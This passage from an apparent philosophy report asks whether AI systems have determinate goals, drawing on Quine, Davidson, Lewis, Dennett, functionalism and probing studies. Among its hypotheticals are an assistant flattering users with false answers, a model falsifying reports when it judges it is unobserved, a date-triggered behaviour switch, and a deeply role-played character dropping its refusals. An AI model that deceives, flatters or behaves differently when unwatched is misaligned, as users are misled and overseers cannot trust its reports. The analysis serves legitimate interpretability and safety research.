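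But several interpretations may be equally good. Byrne suggests that the interpreter should then report that it is indeterminate whether the subject has the belief, and should say the same about any exact physical copy in the same surroundings.

### Two translators with the same evidence

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine argued that a translator who asks speakers about his example word "gavagai" has to translate the question as well. Suppose the translator points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks whether the two are the same gavagai. A "yes" would suggest that the word means the whole rabbit. But if the words for "is the same as" mean "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who is talking about rabbit parts will also say yes.

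Many philosophers were unconvinced, and Quine preferred a second argument, about whole theories. Suppose two translators accept the same scientific theory, A. They agree on how to translate the speaker's remarks about what anyone can see, such as "It's raining". One concludes that the speaker believes A too, while the other concludes that the speaker believes B, a peculiar theory with exactly the same observable consequences. Nothing the speaker says about any observation could show which translator is right, and Quine concluded that there is no fact about which theory the speaker believes. Robert Kirk objected that this argument assumes indeterminacy from the start, because the conclusion follows only if the agreed translations already include every fact about what the speaker means.

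For a network, Quine's evidence would be its outputs on every possible prompt, not its activations. This restriction is hard to justify. Physicists can predict a ball's path from the forces on it or from a rule about the path as a whole, and both methods give the same path. A network that predicted such paths might use either method, and researchers could look inside it for a quantity that represents force. They would have to limit how freely they translate activations, since with an unrestricted alignment map they could find force in almost any network that got the paths right. But if they found it under sensible limits, that would be evidence about how the network works, and under Quine's rule we would have to ignore it.

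### Assuming that the speaker is mostly right

Davidson's interpreter has to work out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time. The interpreter can do this by following the principle of charity, which is to assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two parts coherence and correspondence.) If people say "es regnet" when it is raining, the interpreter should assume that they believe it is raining, and translate the words as "it is raining".

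Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing which sentences the speaker holds true. Byrne points out that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so some of the interpreting is done before the interpreter begins. With the assistant, whether it holds a sentence true is in dispute. When it tells a confident user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may hold that sentence true or may be saying it to please. The principle of charity favours the second reading, because that reading attributes one fewer false belief to the assistant. But that preference comes from the principle, not from evidence about the assistant. Charity is also a riskier assumption for a system whose training partly rewarded saying what people like.

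Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to temperature scales. Davidson reasons that we can use different sentences to record the same thoughts of another person, just as we can use different numbers to record the same temperature. The comparison fits the two exact descriptions of the network that weighed approval against accuracy, but not two interpretations that lead us to expect different answers.

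### Rational subjects and natural contents

Lewis gave the interpreter far more to work with, namely all the physical facts, and proposed constraints on what counts as a solution. The beliefs and desires assigned to Karl, the person being interpreted, should make sense of what he does and be reasonable for him to have, given his life so far. These constraints are meant to be part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so they serve as the "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann said observation couldn't supply.

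Quite different beliefs and desires may fit the same observations and behaviour, so Lewis later added a preference for natural contents, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains. Philosophers use the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Lewis held that we should interpret people as believing that emeralds are green, because green is a natural property and grue isn't.

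The equivalent for the assistant would be a desire to be accurate until 2030 and to please people afterwards. Researchers can partly test for this by telling the assistant that the year is 2031. If its answers didn't change, someone could try to save the hypothesis by adding a further exception, but the preference for natural contents would count against that. However, a developer could train a model to change its behaviour at a certain date, and then an unnatural description would fit much better than a natural one. Naturalness can reasonably decide between descriptions that fit the system's behaviour equally well, but it shouldn't favour a description that fits worse.

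Lewis's standard of a reasonable desire also needs care when applied to networks. According to Schwarz, one of Lewis's principles rules out a basic desire for a saucer of mud. That is sensible for people, but training can give a network goals that are just as odd. The agents in CoinRun ran past the coin to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. An interpreter who ruled out a desire for the wall would have to say that these agents wanted the coin and kept making the same mistake. It would be better to judge what is reasonable by the agent's own history, in which the wall and the reward always came together.

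All of a network's weights, activations and training would therefore count as evidence on Lewis's view. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because others of Karl's kind matter too. It isn't obvious which networks are of the same kind. The kind could include only copies with the same weights, or also every network trained in the same way from a different random start, and those might behave differently.

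Lewis's constraints rule out a huge number of bizarre interpretations, but they don't settle the dispute about the assistant. Accuracy and pleasing people are both fairly natural things to want, and both are reasonable for a system whose training rewarded each of them.

### Patterns in noisy data

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. We treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett starts with pictures made of dots to explain why this method is more than a convenient story.

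A picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A list of every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If random noise flips some of the dots, we can still state the pattern and then list the exceptions. When a quarter of the dots are flipped, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions, so mentioning the bars still saves space. When half are flipped, it saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. A real pattern also improves predictions. With a quarter of the dots flipped, someone who bets on the bars will be right 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

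Dennett extends his argument from dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a computer updates in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours switched on will be on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Nothing in this world is hidden, and the rule predicts all of it perfectly. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess. Someone who realised this could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers likewise know the rule for computing every activation in a neural network, but this doesn't make a description of the network in terms of goals false or useless.

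Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. A hundred of their yes-or-no predictions might turn out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 80 |
| Both wrong | 4 |
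| Only Brown right | 8 |
| Only Jones right | 8 |

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently, and each predicts her behavior correctly 88% of the time. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can learn anything from being wrong. They may even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, Dennett says this need not make Brown's interpretation better, since Jones has been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. He holds that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact decides between them. Because the two interpretations can make different predictions, Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which never disagree about whether water will freeze.

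It is harder to show that a network is in this position. Dennett grants that a close look at what was happening in Ella just before she acted would favour Brown, but taking that look would mean giving up the intentional stance to study her inner workings, which both interpreters had ignored to keep prediction practical. Researchers can examine a network's workings and also run thousands of similar prompts. If Jones were right about long conversations and Brown about short ones, a third interpretation that combined the two would predict better than either. Dennett's conclusion holds only if no such regularity is simple enough to be worth adding to an interpretation.

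Dennett also mentions a case in which the observers agree about everything a machine will do but treat it as two different Turing machines (simple abstract computers), so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. The dispute over "Sydney" would become like this if the two teams agreed about every answer the assistant would give, but one team still called some of those answers mistakes.

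### Are goals a useful fiction?

Critics have complained that goals of this kind are only a convenient way of talking. Dennett replies by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point and not a piece of matter, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but it has no scientific use.

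Popularity isn't enough to make a pattern real either. Some astrologers get rich by selling the elaborate patterns they see in events, but nobody gets rich by betting on them. Describing what people believe also identifies causes. A sign saying "Free Lunch" will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will understand it. What passers-by come to believe predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does.

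Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. When a system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. The test would help rule out the wall that seemed to run a traffic-light program, because the labels for its states follow no rule and the interpreting program would have to list them one by one. It wouldn't necessarily favor Brown's interpretation over Jones's, since both might need only a short program.

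Some people who write about AI safety go further than Dennett and hold that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. They argue that an observer who could calculate everything a network does would not need to attribute goals to it. But Dennett's test doesn't depend on what an observer needs, because the shorter description exists even if some observer can manage without it. The observer's purposes matter only when there are two real patterns to choose from, and Dennett leaves that choice to practical convenience.

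List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a more realist version of the intentional stance. If we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it is one, but not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The test is whether goals and representations sometimes explain the system's actions more accurately, more informatively or more simply than the underlying algorithm does. Knowing the algorithm doesn't make an explanation in terms of goals wrong, just as engineers who know about the electricity in microchips can still talk about software.

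On List's view, a good interpretation is only evidence of a system's goal, so when two interpretations tie, there may still be a fact about the goal that the evidence doesn't reveal. There would be no such fact if being well interpreted were all there is to having a goal. List's test is also mainly about whether a system is an agent. Even if we can't explain the assistant without attributing some goal to it, we might not know whether that goal is accuracy or approval.

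### Apples, thermostats and lookup tables

If predictability is enough for having goals, almost everything may seem to have them. We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, answer that a good explanation has to be accurate, easy to use, and able to make predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently. The apple's desire fails the last requirement, because only its falling tells us when it "wants" to fall. A person's desire for coffee does better, because it lets us predict that someone who has just had several cups won't want another but may want one tomorrow.

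A thermostat is more like the apple than the coffee drinker. We can say that it wants the room to be at 70 degrees, but an engineer's account is almost as simple and also covers what happens when a wire comes loose. The goal also has very little content, since the same device connected to a water tank would "want" a certain water level instead. Interpretivists can accept that thermostats have goals in this minimal sense.

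Lookup tables are a more serious problem, because a table could produce rich behaviour simply by storing it. Lederman and Mahowald describe the early chatbot ELIZA as a lookup table. They argue that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, one could predict its blunders better from the table than from any set of beliefs and desires.

But a big enough table wouldn't blunder. Byrne describes the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores what a typical human would do after every possible history and stimulus, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable but says interpretivists could agree with Peacocke by telling the ideal interpreter about any facts inside the body that would rule out beliefs. Dennett and Davidson didn't think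 the interpreter needed to look inside. Interpretivists who make this change have to explain why facts about the inside can count against a goal but can't also help determine which goal a system has.

No language model is a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no computer could store an answer to each. A model has to produce most of its answers by a process that needs far less storage, and that process may be why an interpretation works on prompts nobody has tried.

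### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers aim to build a thought log, a running list of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. No log could be complete, because a system that believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log would have to include only active or important attitudes.

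Current methods work better for beliefs than for goals. Researchers trained probes to read the state of the board from the activations of a network that plays Othello. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's moves changed to match. But training a probe requires examples with known answers. The researchers had these because they knew where the pieces were, but nobody has a comparable list of a network's goals. A model's written reasoning may mention goals, but Chalmers notes that it often misreports why the model gave its answer.

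The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects that a log of an AI system's attitudes would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. Better methods wouldn't answer this objection. It matters for safety because whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on which attitudes it has. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or defend rules strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

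Chalmers gives no separate reply to this objection, but some of his remarks suggest one. He divides theories of content into those based on what a state carries information about and those based on how the system uses the state. He says that theories based on use often leave a lot indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches. Combining them could help with the assistant. Suppose researchers find a state that makes the assistant agree with the user. The state's effect alone doesn't show whether it stands for "this user is probably right" or "this user wants to hear yes". If the state became more active when users mentioned relevant qualifications, and not when they seemed easily offended, the first reading would be more plausible.

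Chalmers also allows for cases in between. If a model's verdict on a question changes with the phrasing, the model may have no stable belief about the question, only different judgments at different times. A log could record this. Chalmers also calls himself a pluralist about explanation, but he means that an algorithm and a set of attitudes can both explain the same action, not that two conflicting sets of attitudes can.

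The abstract gives two options, but a third is to apply the rule about admissible decompositions to interpretations. The log would then include only the attitudes on which every acceptable interpretation agrees. For example, all acceptable interpretations of the chess program might include the goal of winning but differ over whether it also wants to keep its queen for its own sake. Once people had agreed on which interpretations were acceptable, their preferences among them would not affect the log's contents.

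### Which disagreements matter to an interpreter?

Suppose two research groups divide up an assistant's internal activations in incompatible ways but predict the same answer to every prompt. For Dennett and Davidson, the difference between the two descriptions has no bearing on the assistant's goals, because the behaviour to be interpreted is the same. Lewis would count discoveries about the assistant's internal workings as evidence, but two exact descriptions of the same activations would give him the same physical facts to interpret.

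Lederman and Mahowald similarly expect that progress in interpretability won't undermine the case for attributing beliefs to language models, just as neuroscience doesn't show that people have no beliefs. Inconsistent behaviour could undermine it. In their example, a model says without any evidence that Lu, a professor of French history, teaches at Harvard. It may still be useful to say the model believes this, because we can then predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its other answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, attributing the belief to it wouldn't help us predict what it says. On this view, a model that was this inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs.

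When two interpretations have agreed so far but disagree about new inputs, however, their success at predicting past behaviour doesn't favour either of them in the new cases. Suppose they disagree about one conversation in every 1,000, or 1,000 in a million. If those are the conversations in which the model could falsify a report without anyone noticing, one interpretation may predict that it will and the other that it won't, even though their overall accuracy differs by at most 0.1 percentage points.

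Jones can dismiss a few lost bets as noise because the other bets make up for them, but a developer can't dismiss falsified reports that way. To decide which interpretation to rely on, the developer needs evidence from the model's training or internal workings about why both have worked so far. If the model's honesty turned out to depend on a state that tracks whether anyone is checking, the more worrying prediction would become much more likely. Tests that convincingly imitate those conversations could then show whether the model falsifies reports, even if Brown and Jones still disagreed about what it wants.

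## Can functional role fix a goal?

Suppose researchers did find a state that tracks whether anyone is checking the model's work and makes the model honest when someone is. Functionalists hold that whether a state like this counts as a belief or a goal depends on what activates it, how it combines with other states, and which actions it leads to, not on what it is made of. If they are right, we can find a system's goals by describing what goals do and then looking for states that do it.

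### Writing down what a goal does

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, mention a method for this that Lewis published in 1972. It starts from platitudes, the things everybody knows about beliefs and desires. For the goal of holding a party, the list might include these:

- Someone who has the goal and believes that sending invitations would help tends to send them.
- If one attempt fails, the person tries another.
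- The goal leads to plans, which guide what the person does later.
- The goal ends when the person believes that the party has taken place.

The next step is to replace the mental terms with variables. If G is the goal, B the beliefs and P the plans, the whole list is a statement T(G, B, P). We turn it into

∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

In words, there are states x, y and z such that x and y together tend to cause helpful actions, x persists when an action fails, x leads to z, and so on. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, and it has no mental terms left. If exactly one set of states in a system fits the sentence, the goal is the state in the place of x.

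The method can define goals partly through beliefs and beliefs partly through goals without circularity, because it defines them all at once, much as we solve a pair of equations. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 is enough to find x on its own, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3.

### An agent that keeps its goals in a file

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a memory and often tools. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5. A program records each inhabitant's observations in English sentences. The model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked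 them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its planning.

The sentence about the party does much of what the platitudes require, since it combines with the agent's memories to produce actions and shapes the agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that Lewis's method implies more or less directly that such agents have beliefs and desires, because their designers built them to work as the platitudes describe.

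They reach the same conclusion on several other theories. If desires are dispositions to act, the agent had the desire because it was disposed to bring the party about. Interpretivists can argue that its many conversations make little sense unless it wanted the party. Philosophers who require an internal representation can point to the sentence in the file. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience, such as the view that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. Even among these, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's theory would allow an agent without experiences to count as a borderline believer.

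Some functionalists would exclude these agents too. Psychofunctionalists take the role of a desire from the best scientific theory of human cognition, not from everyday platitudes. If that theory tied desires to a learning system like the one in the human brain, a sentence in a text file wouldn't count as a desire. Critics call this view chauvinistic because it might imply that intelligent aliens have no desires. A developer can mostly ignore the dispute, because an agent with a state that did everything on the list would still organise the party, or do something much more harmful, even if psychologists refused to call the state a desire.

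Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument works best for goals that someone has written down. Suppose the assistant that switches to Sydney ran as an agent with "give accurate answers" in its file. We could replace that sentence with "keep users happy" and see what changed. If the assistant still agreed with confident users just as often, the state causing it to agree would be somewhere in the language model, and nobody has labelled that state.

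### One role, many descriptions

We can describe the sentence about the party as English words, tokens or a string of bits, and it will have the same effects on the agent. Functionalists can say the same about two exact decompositions of a network. If the network gives up accuracy for approval, it does so whichever axes we use to describe its activations. So functionalists can accept that a network has many good decompositions and still deny that we have to pick one to identify its goals.

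This doesn't settle which edit removes a goal and leaves the others unchanged. In the network that weighed approval against accuracy, "approval" and "flattery" were rival candidates for a separate goal. The platitudes don't help, because they describe what a goal does while someone has it but don't specify exactly what would remain without it.

### When more than one state fits

The equations x + y = 10 and xy = 21 have two solutions, since x can be 3 and y 7 or the other way round. A list of platitudes can also have several solutions, and whether that matters depends on how the solutions differ.

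Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found what looks like a harmless case. They had two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose repeatedly between two tasks, and used the choices to give every task a preference score. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores:

predicted score = w · a + b

Here a is the activation at the end of the task's prompt, and w is a direction that the researchers call the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Adding w to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other could also move the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect.

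The preference vector tracks what the model prefers and can change what it chooses, which are two parts of the role of a desire. But it isn't the only candidate for that role. Gilg and colleagues report that several probes at right angles to one another track the preferences, and they don't claim that theirs is unique. The probe also generalised best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. A functionalist can accept this as long as the candidates agree about which tasks the model prefers, because we would then know what the model wants even if we didn't know which state to call the desire.

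A tie between different goals would be worse. Suppose the evidence is mixed about the imagined state that makes the assistant agree with users. The state becomes more active if the user has relevant qualifications, as a belief that the user is right would, but it also makes the assistant praise bad poems, as a desire to please would. If no other state fits either role better, this one nearly fills both, and whether we call it a belief or a desire depends on which platitudes we think matter most. If every other fact about the network also left the choice open, there would be no fact about which it was. There would still be facts about when the state is active and what it does, and those would be enough to predict that the assistant will agree with qualified users and praise bad poems.

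### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can learn only about the structure of the physical world from science. Suppose someone claims that there are four things and some relation R, such that the first has R to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth. In mathematics, any set of pairs counts as a relation. A spoon, a coin, a shoe and a lamp therefore make the claim true, because we can let R be the set of pairs (spoon, coin), (coin, shoe) and (shoe, lamp). We could do the same with any other four objects, so the claim implies only that there are at least four things.

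Lewis's sentence would be almost as empty if we replaced "cause", as well as the mental terms, with variables. If only the words for inputs and outputs kept their meanings, any system with enough states and the right outputs would satisfy the sentence. Having a goal would then depend on behaviour alone, so examining the system's internals would not help us identify its goals.

The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps is closely parallel, because there too we can construct a fit by grouping things however we like.

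The usual reply to Newman is that "cause" keeps its ordinary meaning. Spoons don't cause coins, so the four objects no longer count. But this doesn't rule out a contrived alignment map. When researchers swap activations using such a map, they really do change the network and cause a different answer. The contrived part is the variable, which may combine activations that have nothing in common in how the rest of the network responds to them. A functionalist therefore has to restrict the states as well as the relations, for example by requiring later parts of the network to respond to a state as a unit. Researchers can test this, although someone has to decide how strict the test should be. A sentence in a Smallville agent's memory passes easily, because the program retrieves it whole and gives it to the model.

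### Weights, character or conversation?

A goal also has to belong to something. The assistant might flatter one user while playing a cheerful friend and correct another while playing a strict examiner. We could say that one system has two goals, or that each character has one.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. This lets us talk about what the chatbot knows or wants without crediting the underlying model with human characteristics it lacks. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan had distinguished the bare model, which only continues text, from the whole system built around it. He thought that a simple question-answering system had no beliefs in the proper sense, but that it at least made sense to speak of a whole system having them.

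The boundary between playing a role and really having beliefs or desires can shift as systems gain abilities. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water, but a system with a camera and a robot body could. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) concludes that such additions gradually reduce the need for caution about the word "belief". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer life and a persistent memory would narrow the gap between role-played and real desires. Functionalists should expect this, since each addition lets the system's states fill more of the functional role of beliefs and desires.

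Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets aside whether an AI system's beliefs and desires are real. He says a system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it. This is a low standard, and Chalmers accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can meet it. He attributes a language model's quasi-desires to the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. The thread continues even if the company switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons for choosing the thread over the model or the hardware. The model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves in very different ways in different contexts. The hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can move between data centres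 and one chip can process several conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models creates a new mind, because the new model can't use the old one's internal states. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line that rhymed with "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If another model took over partway through, it would receive the words written so far but might plan a different ending.

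The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a conversation contains any lasting character. One reply may be generated in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and in his view only the transcript connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character emerges between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other, rather than existing inside any model. Following Dennett, they count the character as real because attributing beliefs and desires to it lets us predict the conversation much more efficiently.

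Keeling and Street contrast this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard. We could predict the game from what the queen and the bard want, but it is simpler to suppose there are only two minds, Roberta's and Callum's. Keeling and Street don't think a chatbot's character can be explained away in a similar way.

Beckmann and Butlin also disagree with Birch, and they ran a small experiment on what sustains a character, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They left the transcript unchanged but edited the stored activations from the model's earlier turns, moving them towards its usual assistant character. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a language model every time with the edited ones. So the character depends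 on internal states as well as on the words, although Birch could reply that the model normally computes those states from the transcript and its weights.

Different attitudes may well belong to different things. The goal of holding a party arises and ends while a system is in use, so fixed weights can't contain it, but a conversation or an agent's memory can. A value such as pleasing users is supposed to produce similar goals in conversations that share no memory, so it must depend on something those conversations have in common, such as the weights and the character the model usually plays. The two teams disagree mostly about a value, so they can't settle their dispute by studying one conversation.

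### Do preferences survive a change of character?

A value has to be fairly stable. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown that the models' dispositions to act are robust enough for them to have beliefs and desires. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also raise, but do not examine, the possibility that models are so unlike other minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them.

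Gilg and colleagues tested whether preferences stay the same when a model plays different characters. They gave Gemma harmful and harmless responses on the same topics and compared their scores on the preference vector. On average, the harmful responses scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher when the prompt described an evil character. They also trained a probe on a separate model that only encodes the text, and its scores didn't reverse. The reversal in Gemma therefore probably reflects a change in what it represented as good, not just the different wording.

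The characters had different preferences but seemed to represent them in partly the same way. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but the correlation would have been negative if the probe had only tracked the assistant's preferences. Steering with the assistant's preference vector had a much larger effect, moving the average probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% across six characters.

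So researchers could find the state that plays the role of a desire and still not know what the system will want in its next conversation. A thermostat's dial does the same job at every setting, so finding the dial doesn't tell us where someone will set it.

If a model were like Callum, who has wishes of his own while he plays the bard, we might expect some preferences to show through every character. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences shared across characters and found no clear sign of any. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because they mostly created the characters with prompts, and a preference that matters only in rare situations might not affect choices between ordinary tasks. Their results also differed for the larger Qwen model, where steering had no comparable effect and probes didn't transfer between the default assistant and a version they had fine-tuned into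 a sadist.

How deeply a model takes on a character also seems to matter. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but a model that had taken on the character deeply did not. In the shallow case, the assistant's preferences still controlled what the model would do, much as Callum's wishes limit what his bard does. In the deep case they no longer did, even though both models could sound like Voldemort.

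The accuracy team could therefore be right about the default assistant while the other team is right about a character that appears in long, friendly conversations. A developer who tests only the default assistant would miss that character, even though the same weights produce both.

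## Must a goal be a distinct state inside the network?

Functionalists accept that a goal can be spread through a network in any way, as long as something there functions as a goal. Representationalists hold the stricter view that a system has a goal only if some state inside it represents that goal and helps cause the system's actions. On this view, an assistant could flatter every user without having the goal of pleasing anyone, if nothing inside it represented pleasing people. It therefore matters much more to representationalists whether the parts that researchers find in a network are really separate.

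### Fodor's conditions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner language. Goldstein and Levinstein take from his work the conditions that an internal representation has to affect what the system does and that its effects have to match ordinary reasoning. If one state represents that the train will be late if it snows, and another that it is snowing, the two should together produce a state that represents the train being late. A goal could have the same content as that last state but a different effect, since someone who wanted the train to be late would act to delay it.

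The causal condition rules out some things that look like representations. A probe might correctly read the Othello board from a network's activations even if they contain only the list of moves so far, because the probe could have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. The experiments that edited the Othello network's activations answer this worry, so Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the network represents the board.

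Some people who believe in an inner language make a weaker claim than Fodor did. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) describes the weaker claim as having structured, sentence-like representations, and the stronger claim as also thinking by computing with them. Some philosophers hold that neural networks are compatible only with the weaker claim. The agents in Smallville come closest to fitting the stronger one. They store their goals as sentences, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that English is their language of thought.

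### Sixteen propositions and no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no states of the kind that everyday psychology takes beliefs and desires to be, which are separate states with their own contents and effects. In everyday psychology, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice can want to go to her office both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, yet go because of only one of these desires, even if the other would have been enough without it.

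The dispute about the Canberra assistant is partly of this kind. The assistant may want both to be accurate and to please the user, and either desire would lead it to answer "Canberra" when the user has no opinion. If its desires are like Alice's, there is a fact about which of them produced the answer.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition is a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the property, and an output near 1 means "true". After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

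No single part of Network A encodes the belief that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects many answers, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether that one belief helped produce a particular answer. They also trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differ in many places, but no particular difference encodes the extra belief.

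They conclude that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs, and that the argument extends to desires. They take no position on whether memory does work like this. The argument covers only networks that spread their information widely, whose hidden units stand for nothing in particular, and which researchers intend as models of thinking itself, not of the mechanism that implements it.

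Comparing A with B is a weak test of whether a network can gain one belief at a time, because two networks trained separately on the same sixteen propositions would normally differ too. Beliefs also probably don't have to be separate states to exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that tables and chairs can exist even though quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday view of furniture.

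### Can a direction be the separate state?

Ramsey and colleagues considered the possibility that a network stores propositions separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter one sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence without changing the rest. They conceded that finding such a scheme in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics needed to show that one was likely.

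Researchers have found something close to a distinct state for a single belief inside a language model. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues located the layers that matter most when GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited the model to say "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edit therefore affected more than one sentence, but it didn't change the whole belief, because the model still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

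Other critics suggested that a belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues objected that the pattern lasts only as long as the input, while people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. They also rejected the idea that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They argued that these dispositions are inseparable in Network A, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

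Directions in a modern network's activations are better candidates for distinct states. One direction can be active on a prompt while another isn't, and researchers can remove either and see whether the network's answer changes. The lasting part of the goal would be whatever in the weights activates the direction when the goal is relevant. But Alice's case shows that removing a direction isn't a sufficient test. Without her desire to talk to her research assistant, she might still have gone to the office to send e-mail, and we could wrongly conclude that the desire hadn't mattered. Researchers also have to check which directions were active before the removal.

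Feature dictionaries vary with the random start, but this only partly weakens the reply, because many features recur, and those that don't may together cover a region of activation space that does recur. Two dictionaries that divide the same region differently are a harder case. In the network that weighed approval against accuracy, one description attributes all 3 points of the flattering answer's score to approval. The other attributes 2 points to a preference for answers that are both accurate and pleasing, and 1 to a preference for flattery. If we ask which desire produced the choice, as we did with Alice, the answer depends on which description we use.

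If nothing about the network favours one description over another, the question has no answer, and representationalists would have to give up the everyday assumption that such questions usually have answers. They could still point to a region that carries information about approval and accuracy and causes the network's choices. So they can still require goals to have internal causes, without requiring a separate cause for each goal.

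### From belief conditions to goal conditions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The counterparts for goals in the last column are this report's own analysis.

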